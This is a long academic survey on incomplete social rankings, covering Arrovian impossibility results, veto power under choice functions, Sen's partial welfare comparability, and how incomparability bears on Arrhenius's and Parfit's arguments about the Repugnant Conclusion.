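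Cato proved that a transitive rule that meets unrestricted domain, weak Pareto and independence must be dictatorial if it also meets even minimal comparability. This follows from Weymark's theorem. If the oligarchy had two or more members, one could rank all the options in the reverse order of another. Every pair would then be unranked, and minimal comparability would fail. For example, if Ann ranks x over y over z and Ben ranks z over y over x, the strong Pareto rule leaves every pair unranked. An oligarchy that satisfies minimal comparability can therefore have only one member, who is a dictator.

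A second proposal is regularity, a condition Eliaz and Ok suggested to distinguish unranked pairs from ties. If x and y are unranked, there must be some option z that is better or worse than one of them and unranked against the other. This requires the small-improvement pattern for every unranked pair, whereas avoiding Arrow's dictator requires it only in some cases. Regularity implies minimal comparability, because any unranked pair must come with a ranked one, so it leads to a dictator too. Cato (2020) proved this in *Incompleteness, regularity, and collective preference* and derived further impossibility results from conditions on how the social ranking responds to changes in individual preferences and on when comparable pairs must exist.

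Endriss and Grandi (2016) reach similar conclusions by a more general route in *Graph Aggregation*. They treat a ranking as a set of arrows between options and ask what follows when a rule must preserve a given property of the arrows. If the rule respects unanimity and independence, preserving transitivity is enough to produce an oligarchy. Preserving both transitivity and completeness produces a dictatorship, as in Arrow's theorem, but so does preserving transitivity and the much weaker property of having at least one arrow.

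The argument does not depend on the Pareto condition either. Holliday and Kelley (2020), in *A note on Murakami's theorems and incomplete social choice*, replace it with two mild requirements. First, for any options x and y, some combination of individual rankings must make x socially at least as good as y. Second, at least one combination must make some option socially better than another. They prove that when everyone strictly prefers x to y, a transitive and independent rule meeting these requirements must either always rank x above y, always rank y above x, or always leave the two unranked.

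Some rules do fit the last possibility, absurd as it sounds. For example, a rule could copy Ben's strict preference between two options when Ann is indifferent between them, and leave them unranked in every other case. If everyone strictly prefers x to y, then Ann is not indifferent, so the rule leaves x and y unranked. Adding minimal comparability excludes such rules and leaves only those with a dictator or an inverse dictator, a person whose strict preferences the social ranking always reverses.

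Someone who accepts gaps can question minimal comparability, plausible as it sounds, because it must hold for every logically possible combination of rankings, including one in which two people rank the options in exactly opposite orders. If nothing can justify favouring one of them over the other, it may well be right to leave every pair unranked. A defender of the strong Pareto rule could also restrict the domain, since Arrow accepted that a rule need not cover preferences that people are known not to have. If everyone is sure to prefer a mild tax to a famine, and both are among the options, the strong Pareto rule always ranks at least one pair without any dictator.

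This reply answers the theorem but achieves very little. The rule satisfies minimal comparability by ranking the tax above the famine, but it may still leave unranked every pair of policies that anyone seriously proposes. A society needs to rank the options it is arguing about, and the vetoes still apply to those.

### People with gaps of their own

Weymark let the social ranking be incomplete but assumed that each person could rank everything. If some options cannot be ranked, people's own rankings should often have gaps too. Pini, Rossi and colleagues (2008), in *Aggregating Partially Ordered Preferences*, allow gaps in both individual and social rankings. For example, someone who wants a large, cheap apartment may be unable to rank one of 80 square metres at 100,000 euros against one of 50 square metres at 60,000.

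A dictator can be strong, ordinary or weak. The social ranking is always identical to a strong dictator's ranking, and it always includes an ordinary dictator's strict preferences. If a weak dictator strictly prefers x to y, then x is either ranked above y or unranked against it. A weak dictator can therefore prevent society from ranking y above x, but cannot ensure that it ranks x above y. There can be many weak dictators at once, and under the strong Pareto rule everyone is one.

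That rule still works when individuals have incomplete rankings, and it has no ordinary dictator. Pini and colleagues then require that, in the social ranking, either all the options that nothing beats are equally good or all the options that beat nothing are. They prove that with at least two people and three options, any such rule that respects unanimity and independence has at least one weak dictator. The requirement is demanding, and Ann and Ben's ranking fails both alternatives. Nothing beats x or y, and neither x nor z beats anything, but x is unranked against both y and z, not equal to them.

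For people with complete rankings, Cato's theorem gives a stronger conclusion. Suppose there are finitely many options. If only one is unbeaten, each of the others is beaten by some option, and if several are unbeaten and equally good, they are comparable with one another. Either way at least one pair is comparable, and the same argument applies at the bottom of the ranking. So the condition entails minimal comparability, and the rule has an ordinary dictator. The theorem by Pini and colleagues adds that at least one person still has a special position when individual rankings may have gaps.

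### Giving up more than completeness

Since dropping completeness alone leaves the vetoes in place, several authors have combined it with a second concession.

Bradley would replace transitivity with Suzumura consistency, which bans cycles that include a "better than". The two are equivalent if the ranking must be complete, but Suzumura consistency is weaker if it may be incomplete. Cato (2023), in *Potential rationality in collective decision-making*, defends Suzumura consistency as the exact condition under which a ranking can be extended to a complete and transitive one without reversing any of its comparisons. He shows that the field expansion lemma fails when this condition replaces transitivity, so different people may have power over different pairs of alternatives.

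Suppose that Ann alone decides between x and y, and that every other comparison requires unanimity. Ann prefers x to y, so x is socially better than y. Ann and Ben both prefer y to z, so y is socially better than z. Transitivity would then require x to be socially better than z even though Ben disagrees, which would extend Ann's power to a pair she was not given to decide. Suzumura consistency lets x and z stay unranked. No cycle can arise, because every social comparison under this rule agrees with Ann's ranking.

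This is of limited use for giving each person a private sphere. If Ben also decides between x and z, then z beats x, x beats y and y beats z, which is the cycle in Sen's liberal paradox, with Ann as Prude and Ben as Lewd.

The social ranking could also come in degrees. Under what Duddy and Piggins call the proportional rule, the degree to which x is socially better than y is roughly the share of people who prefer x to y. If one person in a thousand prefers y, the degree falls from 1 to 0.999, whereas the strong Pareto rule would leave the pair unranked. Anyone who prefers y still has a veto of a sort, since they can keep the degree below 1, but nobody can bring it down to 0 alone.

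Whether this escapes the oligarchy theorem depends on what transitivity means for degrees. Ann prefers x to y and y to z, while Ben prefers y to z and z to x. So z is better than x to degree one half, and x is better than y to degree one half, but z is better than y to degree 0, because both prefer y to z. Duddy and Piggins prove that if two positive degrees must always combine into a positive one, the members of the oligarchy regain their full vetoes. The proportional rule is transitive only under a weaker requirement, such as that z be better than y to at least the sum of the two degrees minus one, which is 0 here. The circle produced by the preferences of Ann, Ben and Dan also meets this requirement. Each option in it is better than the next to degree two thirds, and nothing in the ranking favours one of them over the others.

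Holliday and Kelley attribute the problem to independence. They argue that weakening transitivity is not enough, because vetoes survive even if the social ranking only has to avoid cycles of "better than". A 1977 result they cite shows that some voter has a veto whenever there are at least as many options as voters, provided the rule treats options alike and extra support never hurts an option.

They compare the circle with another case. In both, Ann and Dan prefer x to y and Ben prefers y to x, but in the new case everyone ranks z last. It seems reasonable there to call x better than y, because two people out of three prefer it and nothing complicates the matter. In the circle, the three options are in symmetrical positions. If a rule that treats all people alike and all options alike called x better than y, it would also have to call y better than z and z better than x, which no ranking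 can do. The rule therefore cannot rank x above y in the circle. Independence requires the same verdict on x and y in both cases, so the rule cannot rank x above y in the new case either.

On Holliday and Kelley's alternative to Arrow's independence condition, the support for x over y still depends only on how people rank those two, but how much support x needs to count as better depends on the rest of the preferences. x may need little support when z is out of contention and more when the three options form a circle. If the social ranking may also have gaps that could not be ties, several existing voting methods qualify without any dictator or oligarchy. One of them is Split Cycle, in which a majority victory counts unless it is among the narrowest in some circle of victories. They find that some of the qualifying rules are even transitive.

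The drawback is that preferences about z can now affect whether x is better than y, which Arrow wanted to exclude. This seems acceptable for elections, and the example of the circle is a good reason to think that Arrow asked for too much. It is less clearly acceptable for judgements of value. Whether one distribution of income is better than another perhaps should not depend on what people think of a third that nobody is considering.

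## Does the conflict return when society has to pick one option?

Replacing the dictator with vetoes gives society a consistent ranking, but society still has to choose an option. As Weymark observed, treating disagreements as ties would not narrow down the maximal options. If everyone has a veto, the maximal options are the Pareto set, which contains every option for which no alternative is better for someone and worse for nobody.

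The Pareto set can be very large. Suppose Ann and Ben have 100 coins to divide, and each cares only about getting more. The strong Pareto rule rules out any division with coins left over, but it leaves the other 101 divisions unranked against one another, including the two in which one person gets everything.

### Choosing without a ranking

Perhaps society does not need a ranking at all. The economist James Buchanan objected in 1954 that Arrow's demand for a rational social ranking treated society as a being separate from its members. Arrow replied that transitivity secures "the independence of the final choice from the path to it", as Cato (2017) recounts in *Collective rationality and decisiveness coherence*.

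Majority voting shows what Arrow was worried about. Given Ann, Ben and Dan's preferences, x beats y, y beats z and z beats x. If they vote on x and y first, x wins and then loses to z, so z is the final winner. If they start with y and z, the final winner is x, and if they start with x and z, it is y, so whoever sets the order of the votes decides the outcome.

But a choice can be independent of its path without a complete and transitive ranking behind it. A choice function specifies, for every menu of options, which of them society may choose, and it must always allow at least one. Kretz and Puppe (2025), in *Arrovian Independence and the Aggregation of Choice Functions*, note that Arrow himself thought it would be enough for a group to be able to make choices. In 1973 Charles Plott turned Arrow's remark about paths into a condition on choice functions, called path independence. If C(S)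 is the set of options that society may choose from menu S, then for any menus S and T,

C(S ∪ T) = C(C(S) ∪ C(T)).

If society splits a menu in two, draws up a shortlist from each part and then chooses from the combined shortlists, it gets the same result as choosing from the whole menu at once.

Choosing the Pareto set meets this condition. In Ann and Ben's original case, the shortlist from x and z contains both, and the shortlist from y and z contains only y. The combined shortlists contain all three options, and society may choose x or y from them. If it starts with x and y, it keeps both, and adding z does not change the result.

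Path independence is equivalent to two simpler conditions together. Contraction consistency requires that any option society may choose from a menu remain acceptable in every smaller menu that contains it. The Aizerman condition requires that removing unacceptable options from a menu never make another option newly acceptable.

### The veto survives

*Impossibility theorems without collective rationality* (Blair, Bordes and colleagues, 1976) proves that at least one person has a veto under any path-independent choice function that meets Arrow's other conditions, restated for choices from pairs. If everyone prefers x to y, society must choose only x from the two. What society may choose from x and y must depend only on how people rank x against y. If a person with a veto prefers x to y, society may choose x from that pair, whatever everyone else wants.

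Path independence brings the veto back. Say that x beats y if society would choose only x from the two, and suppose that x beats y and y beats z. To choose from all three, society could first narrow x and y to x and then choose between x and z. Or it could first narrow y and z to y and then choose between x and y, which leaves x. Path independence requires the same result either way, so x must beat z. This makes "beats" transitive, which is all that the proof of the oligarchy theorem needs from the social ranking.

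Weaker requirements still leave some people with vetoes. Cato shows that for rules meeting Arrow's other conditions, an oligarchy exists if and only if the social ranking meets a consistency condition involving decisive groups, whose members always get their way when they agree. If society ranks x above y and a decisive group unanimously prefers y to z, society must rank x above z, and likewise if the group unanimously prefers x to y and society ranks y above z. The result carries over to choice functions. Blair and Pollak (1982), in *Acyclic Collective Choice Rules*, required only that the social "better than" relation have no cycles, and found that if there are more options than people, someone still has a veto over at least a certain number of pairs.

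Kretz and Puppe study a stricter kind of independence, on which society's verdict about an option in a menu depends only on which people would choose that option from that menu. With path independence, this leaves only oligarchic rules, which accept whatever any oligarch would choose. If everyone is an oligarch, a compromise can be acceptable against each alternative separately but not against both together. Suppose Ann prefers a large park to a small one and a small one to no park, and Ben has the reverse ranking. From any two of these options, society may choose either, but from all three it may choose only the large park or no park, because the small park is nobody's first choice.

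The strong Pareto rule keeps the small park but violates Kretz and Puppe's version of independence. If Ben moves the large park above the small one but still ranks having no park first, both people prefer the large park to the small one. The rule then drops the small park, although each person would still choose the same option from the three.

A veto-free rule is possible if society gives up the Aizerman condition as well. It can then accept any option that a fixed share of people would choose. With 1,000 people and three options, the quota can be as high as 334, since at least one option must have that many supporters. But if there are as many options as people, each option might have only one supporter, so the quota has to fall to one person, and everyone can again keep their favourite acceptable. If society also wants contraction consistency, the quota for a small menu cannot effectively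 exceed the quota for a larger menu that contains it. The number of options that could ever arise then limits the quota for every menu.

Giving up contraction consistency removes the vetoes more thoroughly. Suppose society gives three, two and one points for first, second and third place, and scores each menu separately. Two voters rank x over y over z, two rank z over x over y, and three rank y over z over x. Then y wins with 15 points, against 14 for z and 13 for x. If z drops out, x wins, because four of the seven voters prefer it to y. This method meets the restated conditions on unanimity and independence, and it gives nobody a veto because it is a majority vote when there are two options. But anyone who wants x can get it by removing z from the menu. Arrow wanted to avoid this kind of path dependence.

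Sen proved a related theorem in 1993 without requiring choices from different menus to be consistent. In his version, some groups can block an option whenever a certain other option is on the menu, whatever else is on it. Kretz and Puppe object that this condition brings back the connection between menus that dropping consistency was supposed to remove.

### Picking exactly one

Society may find several options acceptable, but it eventually has to choose one. If it chooses consistently, Arrow's theorem applies in full.

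Suppose a rule picks exactly one option from every menu and meets contraction consistency. Whatever it picks from three options, it must also pick from the two pairs among them that contain that option. That option beats the other two, so no three options can form a cycle, and the choices from pairs amount to a complete and transitive ranking. If the rule also meets Arrow's conditions of unrestricted domain, weak Pareto and independence, it must have a dictator.

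For example, Ann and Ben might agree to pick whichever maximal option comes first in the alphabet. This seems fair to both of them, though it favors options that come earlier in the alphabet. Suppose Ben still ranks y over z over x, but Ann now ranks z over x over y. Both prefer z to x, so the maximal options are y and z, and they pick y. If z is not available, they disagree about x and y, so both are maximal and they pick x. Their choice between x and y therefore depends on whether z is available, even though they don't pick z in either case.

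The alphabetical rule has no dictator because it breaks contraction consistency. This is a much less serious flaw than dictatorship, and many committees could accept it. But someone who gave up completeness to keep society's decisions consistent loses some of that consistency when society has to choose.

### Staying put

Most societies already have some arrangement in place when they choose. A society with an incomplete ranking would naturally keep that arrangement unless another is better. If Ann again ranks x over y over z and Ben ranks y over z over x, the option they end up with depends on the one they start with.

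| Current option | Better options | Result |
|---|---|---|
| x | none | x stays |
| y | none | y stays |
| z | y | they move to y |

Ann and Ben each get their favourite if it is already in place. From z they can move only to y. They cannot move to x, although it is also maximal, because Ben prefers z to x. Treating their disagreements as ties would change nothing, since the rule never moves between equally good options.

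Equal vetoes therefore give people unequal power. If x is in place, Ann's veto is enough to keep it, while Ben's veto prevents society from ranking x above y but does not get him y. If 999 people out of a thousand want to replace a stadium with a hospital and one objects, the stadium stays. If the hospital had been there first, it would have stayed instead. The ranking is the same in both cases, so the bias towards the status quo comes entirely from the rule society uses to choose from the ranking.

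The rule does have the advantage of stopping Ann and Ben from ending up with an option they both like less than the one they started with. If they could move between unranked options whenever they liked, they might go from y to x and then from x to z. Neither move is to a worse option, but both people prefer y to z. Keeping y on the shortlist, as path independence requires, would also prevent this. Letting them move to any maximal option would remove the bias without leading to z, but it would let Ann or Ben override the other.

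### Condemning clear injustice

Sen used the abolition of slavery to argue that people can agree to condemn an arrangement without agreeing on what should replace it. An incomplete ranking can therefore count against the status quo, because an arrangement that is clearly worse than an available alternative is not maximal.

This is a good defence of incomplete rankings in general but a poor one of the strong Pareto rule. If even one slaveholder prefers to keep slavery, the rule leaves slavery and abolition unranked. In Sen's own example, the rule cannot rank burning Rome below leaving the city alone, because Nero supposedly enjoyed watching the fire and would have been worse off without it. To condemn clear injustice, a ranking has to weigh one person's gains against another's losses.

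Sen (1970), in *Interpersonal Aggregation and Partial Comparability*, observed that economists had considered only two extreme positions on comparing welfare between people. Some, like Alfred Marshall, treated it as fully comparable, and others, like Lionel Robbins, as not comparable at all. Yet people often make judgements that require only partial comparability. For example, one can be sure that the Romans lost more from the burning of Rome than Nero gained without knowing exactly how much a Roman's loss counts against Nero's pleasure.

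Sen represented this by a set of admissible weights. Suppose uᵢ(x) measures person i's welfare in x on that person's own scale, and a weight bᵢ converts it to a common scale. Then x is at least as good as y if and only if

Σᵢ bᵢ(uᵢ(x) − uᵢ(y)) ≥ 0

for every admissible combination of weights. If all positive weights are admissible, this gives the strong Pareto rule. If only one combination is admissible, it gives a complete utilitarian ranking by total welfare. The sets in between give a family of quasi-orderings, and narrowing the set never removes an "at least as good as" comparison, because fewer weights have to agree.

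Now give Ann and Ben some numbers that fit their original rankings.

| Option | Ann's welfare | Ben's welfare |
|---|---|---|
| x | 10 | 2 |
| y | 8 | 8 |
| z | 6 | 5 |

Let w be the number of Ann's units that one of Ben's units is worth. From x to y, Ann loses 2 units and Ben gains 6, so y is better than x if 6w is greater than 2, that is, if w is above 1/3. From x to z, Ann loses 4 and Ben gains 3, so z is better than x only if w is above 4/3. Both people prefer y to z, so y is better than z for every positive w.

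| Admissible values of w | x and y | x and z | Maximal options |
|---|---|---|---|
| any positive number | unranked | unranked | x and y |
| 1/4 to 4 | unranked | unranked | x and y |
| 1/2 to 2 | y is better | unranked | y |
| exactly 1 | y is better | x is better | y |

With w between 1/2 and 2, the ranking still has a gap, but y is better than both other options, so Ann and Ben know what to choose. Ann has also lost her veto, because y ranks above x even though she prefers x. She loses it because the ranking compares welfare, not because it is incomplete, and the comparison uses information that Arrow's framework excludes. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Sen took Arrow's theorem to show that people's preference orderings don't provide enough information for satisfactory social choices.

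The method works best when many people gain and few lose. If no admissible weight is more than k times another, a change is certain to be an improvement when the total gains, measured on people's own scales, are more than k times the total losses. If 100,000 Romans each lost as much as Nero gained, leaving Rome alone was better for any k below 100,000. If the 999 people who want a hospital would each gain as much as the objector would lose, the hospital is better for any k below 999. When gains and losses are roughly equal, as between x and z, even a narrow range of weights may leave the options unranked.

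Sen's method requires comparing gains and losses but not absolute levels of welfare, so adding 100 to all of Ann's numbers would not change any result. Roberts (2006), in *Social Choice Theory and the Informational Basis Approach*, reports that if gains are fully comparable and levels are not, the only rules that meet Arrow's remaining conditions are weighted sums of welfare. If the rule must also treat people alike, only the ordinary utilitarian sum remains.

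Such sums ignore how unequally people share welfare, and comparing welfare levels as well does not wholly solve the problem. In Roberts's example, a society judges that welfare of 10 each for two people is as good as 8 for one and 14 for the other. Doubling the loss and the gain gives 6 and 18, which the society must then judge just as good, however much the growing inequality matters to people. Partial comparability can also be used without sums. *Aggregation of incomplete ordinal preferences with approximate interpersonal comparisons* (Pivato 2010) characterises incomplete rankings that instead give priority to the worst off.

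Someone still has to decide which weights are admissible. Ann would like the range to extend below 1/3, because x would then stay maximal. Ben would like it to stop above 1/3. Admitting every weight that either of them thinks reasonable would give Ann back her veto if she sincerely believed that one of Ben's units is worth only a quarter of hers.

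## Which steps in the impossibility proofs of population ethics can incomparability block?

Partial comparisons of welfare help Ann and Ben because both of them exist whatever they choose. Population ethics also compares outcomes with different numbers of people. *The Impossibility of a Satisfactory Population Ethics* (Arrhenius 2011) proves that conflicts remain there even with complete information about everyone's welfare, including how it compares between people. Unlike Arrow's theorem, Arrhenius's theorem does not require a complete ranking, so leaving pairs of outcomes unranked avoids it only if doing so violates one of its conditions.

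### Two routes to the Repugnant Conclusion

In 1984 Derek Parfit described the Repugnant Conclusion, the claim that for any population of people with very high welfare, there is a better one, other things being equal, in which everyone has very low positive welfare. Parfit imagined that lives at the lower level might have no pleasures beyond muzak and potatoes. Total utilitarianism, which ranks populations by their total welfare, implies the Repugnant Conclusion. For example, a billion people at level 100 have a total of 100 billion, which is less than the total for 101 billion people at level 1.

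Rejecting total utilitarianism is not enough to avoid the conclusion, because much weaker principles also lead to it. Arrhenius's *Population Ethics and Conflict-of-Value Imprecision* sets out two derivations. One combines the following conditions.

- Quantity: for any positive welfare level, any slightly lower positive level and any number of people at the higher level, there is a larger number of people at the lower level whose existence would be better.
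- Finite Fine-grainedness: one can get from any welfare level to any other in a finite number of slight steps, such as adding a minor pain or shortening a life by a minute.

Suppose everyone in population A has a wonderful life. Quantity implies that some larger population B, with slightly lower welfare, is better than A, that some still larger population C is better than B, and so on. Finite Fine-grainedness implies that the series can reach a population Z whose lives are barely worth living. "Better than" is transitive, so Z is better than A.

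The other derivation does not assume Quantity. It uses two different conditions.

- Dominance Addition: raising the welfare of everyone in a population and adding people with positive welfare makes the population better.
- Inequality Aversion: for any high, middle and low welfare levels and any number of people at the high level, there is a larger number of people at the low level such that it would be better if everyone in both groups were at the middle level.

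Parfit's numbers show how they work together.

| Population | Number of people | Welfare level |
|---|---|---|
| A | N | 100 |
| A+ | N, and a million times as many others | 101 for the N people, 95 for the others |
| B | as many as in A+ | 99 |

Dominance Addition makes A+ better than A. If a million times N is enough people, Inequality Aversion makes B better than A+, so B is better than A. Repeating the two steps leads down to Z.

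Inequality Aversion rules out views on which no number of gains to the worst off can make up for a loss to the best off. Despite its name, it demands little equality, since a view that satisfies it can still require a hundred people to rise from 0 to 10 to make up for one person's fall from 20 to 10.

### A theorem that does not need completeness

Neither derivation uses completeness. Each condition directly implies that one population is better than another, and the derivations combine these rankings using only transitivity. Neither contains the step from "not worse" to "at least as good", which incompleteness blocks in Arrow's proof.

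Arrhenius's impossibility theorems work in the same way. Arrhenius (1999), in *An Impossibility Theorem in Population Axiology with Weak Ordering Assumptions*, says that an earlier theorem of his assumed that populations differing only in size and welfare were always comparable. He drops that assumption and requires only that "at least as good as" be a quasi-ordering. No quasi-ordering of populations meets the following five conditions.

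1. Quality Addition: there is some population with very high welfare such that adding it to any population is at least as good as adding any number of people with very low positive welfare.
2. Minimal Non-Extreme Priority: there is some number of people such that having all of them at a very high level and one other person slightly below zero is at least as good as having all of them, and that person, at a very low positive level.
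3. Minimal Inequality Aversion: this is Inequality Aversion with "at least as good" in place of "better".
4. Non-Sadism: adding any number of people with positive welfare is at least as good as adding any number with negative welfare.
5. Egalitarian Dominance: if two populations are the same size, and one is perfectly equal and everyone in it is better off than everyone in the other, it is better.

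The proof uses five populations. Let p be a number of people that satisfies Quality Addition, q a number that satisfies Minimal Non-Extreme Priority, and r the number of worse-off people that Minimal Inequality Aversion requires when p + q people are at the top. Levels 1, 2 and 3 are very low but positive.

| Population | Who exists | Condition that makes it at least as good as the next |
|---|---|---|
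| P₁ | p + q people at a very high level, one slightly below zero | Minimal Non-Extreme Priority |
| P₂ | p people at a very high level, q + 1 at level 3 | Quality Addition |
| P₃ | p + q + r people at level 3 | Egalitarian Dominance, which makes it better |
| P₄ | p + q + r people at level 2 | Minimal Inequality Aversion |
| P₅ | p + q people at a very high level, r at level 1 | Non-Sadism, which leads back to P₁ |

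Each population is at least as good as the next, P₃ is strictly better than P₄, and the series returns to its start. By transitivity, P₁ would have to be better than itself.

The 2011 theorem uses weaker conditions. For example, it replaces Quality Addition with a condition meant to rule out the Very Repugnant Conclusion, which says that a population of horribly suffering people and enough lives barely worth living can be better than one in which everyone has a wonderful life. The proof is longer but ends in the same contradiction: one population is both worse than another and at least as good as it. Giving up transitivity would block this proof, but Arrhenius argues that he can restate the theorem without transitivity, in terms of what one ought to choose, and that every available action is then forbidden.

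Incompleteness is not a separate way out of Arrhenius's theorem, because a theory that leaves P₂ and P₃ unranked violates Quality Addition just as much as one that ranks P₃ higher. Moberger (2024), in *Impossible Ethics*, nevertheless describes the choice as one between incompleteness, incoherence and intuitive intolerability, and quotes Jeff McMahan's worry that any moral theory that is both complete and coherent may have intolerable implications.

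Those who believe in gaps have to weaken the conditions, replacing "at least as good as" with "not worse than". The circle is then harmless, because "not worse than" need not be transitive in an incomplete ranking. The weakened conditions are very easy to meet. Suppose two populations of the same size are each lined up from best off to worst off, and one ranks at least as high as the other if and only if it is at least as well off at every place. All other pairs are unranked. This quasi-ordering satisfies Egalitarian Dominance and all four weakened conditions, but it cannot rank any two populations of different sizes, even a billion wonderful lives and two billion lives of torment. Like the strong Pareto rule, it is consistent because it leaves so many pairs unranked.

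### Parfit's imprecise equality

A more useful ranking would need a reason to have gaps in some places and not others. Parfit (2014), in *How we can avoid the repugnant conclusion*, first suggested that two worlds are less precisely comparable if they contain different numbers of people. Arrhenius and Stefánsson point out that if such worlds were never comparable, a mostly miserable Stone Age population would be no worse than a huge one living in luxury. The proposal also does not affect conditions that compare populations of the same size, such as Inequality Aversion. Arrhenius (2016), in *Population Ethics and Different-Number-Based Imprecision*, examined the proposal critically. Parfit had already changed his mind by the time his own article appeared in the same journal issue.

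Parfit (2016), in *Can We Avoid the Repugnant Conclusion?*, traces the gaps to a conflict between the quality of people's lives and the quantity of welfare. He argues that when two things differ greatly in kind, they may be only imprecisely equal, meaning that they are comparable but neither is better and they are not exactly equal. This idea is close to parity, and Chang's *Parity, Imprecise Comparability, and the Repugnant Conclusion* discusses how the two differ. Like options on a par, imprecisely equal populations are unranked.

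Parfit applies this to the Quantity sequence by denying that B is better than A. B has more people but slightly worse lives, so the two are at most imprecisely equal. Since imprecise equality is not transitive, each population can be not worse than the one before, even though Z is worse than A. He therefore gives up Quantity but keeps a version with "not worse" in place of "better".

He supports this with arguments of the same form that lead to other conclusions he finds unacceptable. Suppose that it would always be better to live much longer at a slightly lower quality of life. Then an extremely long life with only the pleasures of a baby who never develops would be better than the best life an adult could have. He thinks we should reject this conclusion, and that small steps mislead us because we look at them one at a time. In the same way, many acts that each pollute very little can together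 do great damage.

Hájek and Rabinowicz use their relation "almost better" to explain why the steps are tempting. If B is only almost better than A, people will easily mistake this for "better". This explains the appeal of Quantity more satisfactorily than Parfit does. However, Arrhenius and Stefánsson wonder whether one ought to choose an option that every permissible ordering but one ranks higher. If so, the argument can be made again with "more worth choosing" in place of "better".

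### Gaps that no number of people can close

An ordinary gap in the ranking would not stop the Quantity sequence. If a writer's career is unranked against a doctor's, improving the writer's career enough will usually make it better than the doctor's. Likewise, if B is unranked against A, B would presumably become better than A once it had enough people, and the sequence could continue with the larger B. Rabinowicz (2022), in *Can Parfit's Appeal to Incommensurabilities Block the Continuum Argument*, concludes that the gap must be persistent to block the sequence, meaning that no increase in numbers closes it. He accepts that such gaps are highly atypical but thinks that parity can explain them. Perhaps one may reasonably prefer the smaller population with better lives, however large the other is.

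Thornley (2023), in *Papers in Population Ethics*, argues that lexical views, on which enough wonderful lives are better than any number of lives barely worth living, face a dilemma. Somewhere between these two kinds of life, there must be a good life and a slightly worse good life such that either a single life of the better kind is better than any number of the worse kind, or the gap between them is radical. If the gap is radical, then for any number of the better lives, some number of the worse lives is not worse, yet no number of the worse lives is better than even one of the better lives. So a trillion people at level 49 might be no better than a single person at level 50. This is only slightly easier to believe than that the single person is better.

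Thornley argues that the opposing views, on which enough good lives can outweigh anything, face a dilemma about as bad. Either the boundary between good and bad lives is so sharp that two extra hangnails' worth of pain can move a long life across it, or there are equally radical gaps elsewhere. He therefore does not conclude that we should accept the Repugnant Conclusion.

Broome (2025), in *The Continuum Fallacy in Moral Philosophy*, thinks that incomparability is not needed. Parfit's own premise, which is weaker than Quantity, is that for any population there is some slight loss of welfare that a larger population could make up for. This does not imply that the series reaches Z. The losses may keep shrinking, so that the welfare levels approach a floor far above the level of lives barely worth living.

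For example, suppose a population of n people at welfare level w has a score of w × n/(n + 1), and populations with higher scores are always better. Nine people at level 100 score 90. Nineteen people at level 95 score 90.25, so that population is better, and a still larger population at a level a little above 90.25 is better again. The series can go on forever, but no population in it has a welfare level of 90 or below. This ranking is complete, and it satisfies Parfit's premise without implying the Repugnant Conclusion.

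Quantity is stronger because it applies to any slight loss. If "slight" means one level, Quantity fails in the example, since 99 people at level 100 score 99 and no number of people at level 99 can match them. Broome thinks that we can't reliably tell the two premises apart by intuition. He doubts that intuition clearly supports even the weaker one, because many people think that adding a person to the world is neither good nor bad. For instance, economists who estimate the value of road safety count the lives it saves but not the children the survivors will later have.

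Broome is right that the floor, not the gap, stops the argument. A gap can be persistent only where there is such a floor, and the floor blocks the derivation whether the populations below it are worse or unranked. But gaps still affect how hard the result is to accept. Parfit wanted to avoid saying that a slight loss of quality outweighs any gain in numbers. With a complete ranking, one has to say that at some step such a loss at least balances every gain in numbers, and in the example it outweighs them all. Broome thinks nobody who understands the floor should find this uncomfortable, but the comparison between levels 100 and 99 suggests that many people still will.

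Another way to avoid the conclusion with a complete ranking is to reject Finite Fine-grainedness. One lexical view that Thornley describes ranks populations by their total of higher goods, such as autonomy and meaning, and uses lower goods, such as sensual pleasure, only to break ties. If lives barely worth living contain no higher goods, no number of them can be better than A. Thornley reports that all six of Arrhenius's theorems depend on Finite Fine-grainedness, either for their proofs or for the plausibility of their conditions.

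He then shows that risk restores the conflict. His versions of the conditions replace a slight loss to one person with a slightly higher chance of a loss, and require that a large enough gain to others can make up for it. If the lexical view ranks gambles by their expected higher goods first, even a one-in-a-billion risk to those goods outweighs any gain in lower goods, so the view violates these conditions.

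### Small losses and large gains

Incomparability blocks the sequence built from Dominance Addition and Inequality Aversion less easily. Parfit accepts that A+ is better than A, so he has to deny that B is better than A+. He again appeals to quality, claiming that B and A+ are imprecisely equal because the best lives in A+ are at level 101 and the best in B are only at 99.

Parfit finds his claim about B and A+ much harder to defend than his answer to a similar argument with bigger steps. In that argument, N people at level 100 give way to N people at level 200 and a million times as many at level 1, and then to a population of the same total size with everyone at level 2. He says this last change makes things worse, because it would leave no art, science, deep love or friendship. That is a far greater loss than the slight one from 101 to 99. Parfit admits that his claim about B and A+ "would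 not be in itself plausible". He defends it only on the grounds that the Repugnant Conclusion is even harder to believe, and that an argument fails if rejecting one of its premises is less implausible than accepting its conclusion.

Arrhenius doubts that there is a conflict of values here. In the change from A+ to B, the best things in life may get slightly worse for N people, but they may get better for a million times as many, whose welfare rises from 95 to 99. If quality matters, this seems to count in favour of B.

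He also shows that Inequality Aversion follows, given Finite Fine-grainedness, from a weaker-looking condition called Non-Elitism. Non-Elitism says that for any person at a high level, there is some number of people at a lower level such that it would be better to lower her slightly and raise all of them to meet her, whoever else exists at the levels in between. For example, one person might fall from 101 to 100 while many others rise from 95 to 100. If there are enough people at 95, one can do this for each person at 101, using a new group each time, and then bring everyone at 100 down to 99 in the same way. Each application involves one slight loss and many gains at least as large.

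This removes the usual reason for expecting a gap, because Non-Elitism never requires weighing a few great losses against many small gains, which can be hard. Even if one slight loss to a well-off person were unranked against one similar gain to a worse-off person, Arrhenius argues, the gap should close as more people gain. A defender of Parfit would have to say that it never closes, so that no number of people gaining five levels could make up for one person losing one. Arrhenius and Stefánsson call this too implausible.

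Parfit could still reply that rejecting Non-Elitism is less implausible than accepting the Repugnant Conclusion. But anyone can reject Non-Elitism for that reason, with or without gaps in the ranking. The gaps only let Parfit avoid saying that the one loss outweighs all the gains. They don't explain why the gains don't outweigh the loss.

### Lives that keep the best things

Parfit's reason for gaps applies only if the best things in life disappear on the way to Z, but lives can be barely worth living in several ways. In what he calls Drab Z, the lives contain nothing bad and very little good. In Roller-Coaster Z, they contain all the good things that lives in A do, but also so much suffering that they are barely worth living. In Short-Lived Z, they are wonderful but very brief. Parfit builds his answer around Drab Z and says that Roller-Coaster Z raises questions he will not discuss.

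Arrhenius imagines someone who has sixty splendid years followed by twenty of horrible suffering. Her life as a whole might be barely worth living even though it contains the best things in life. We could therefore move from Population A to Roller-Coaster Z by steps in which the good things never get worse, so Parfit's conflict between quality and quantity would not arise.

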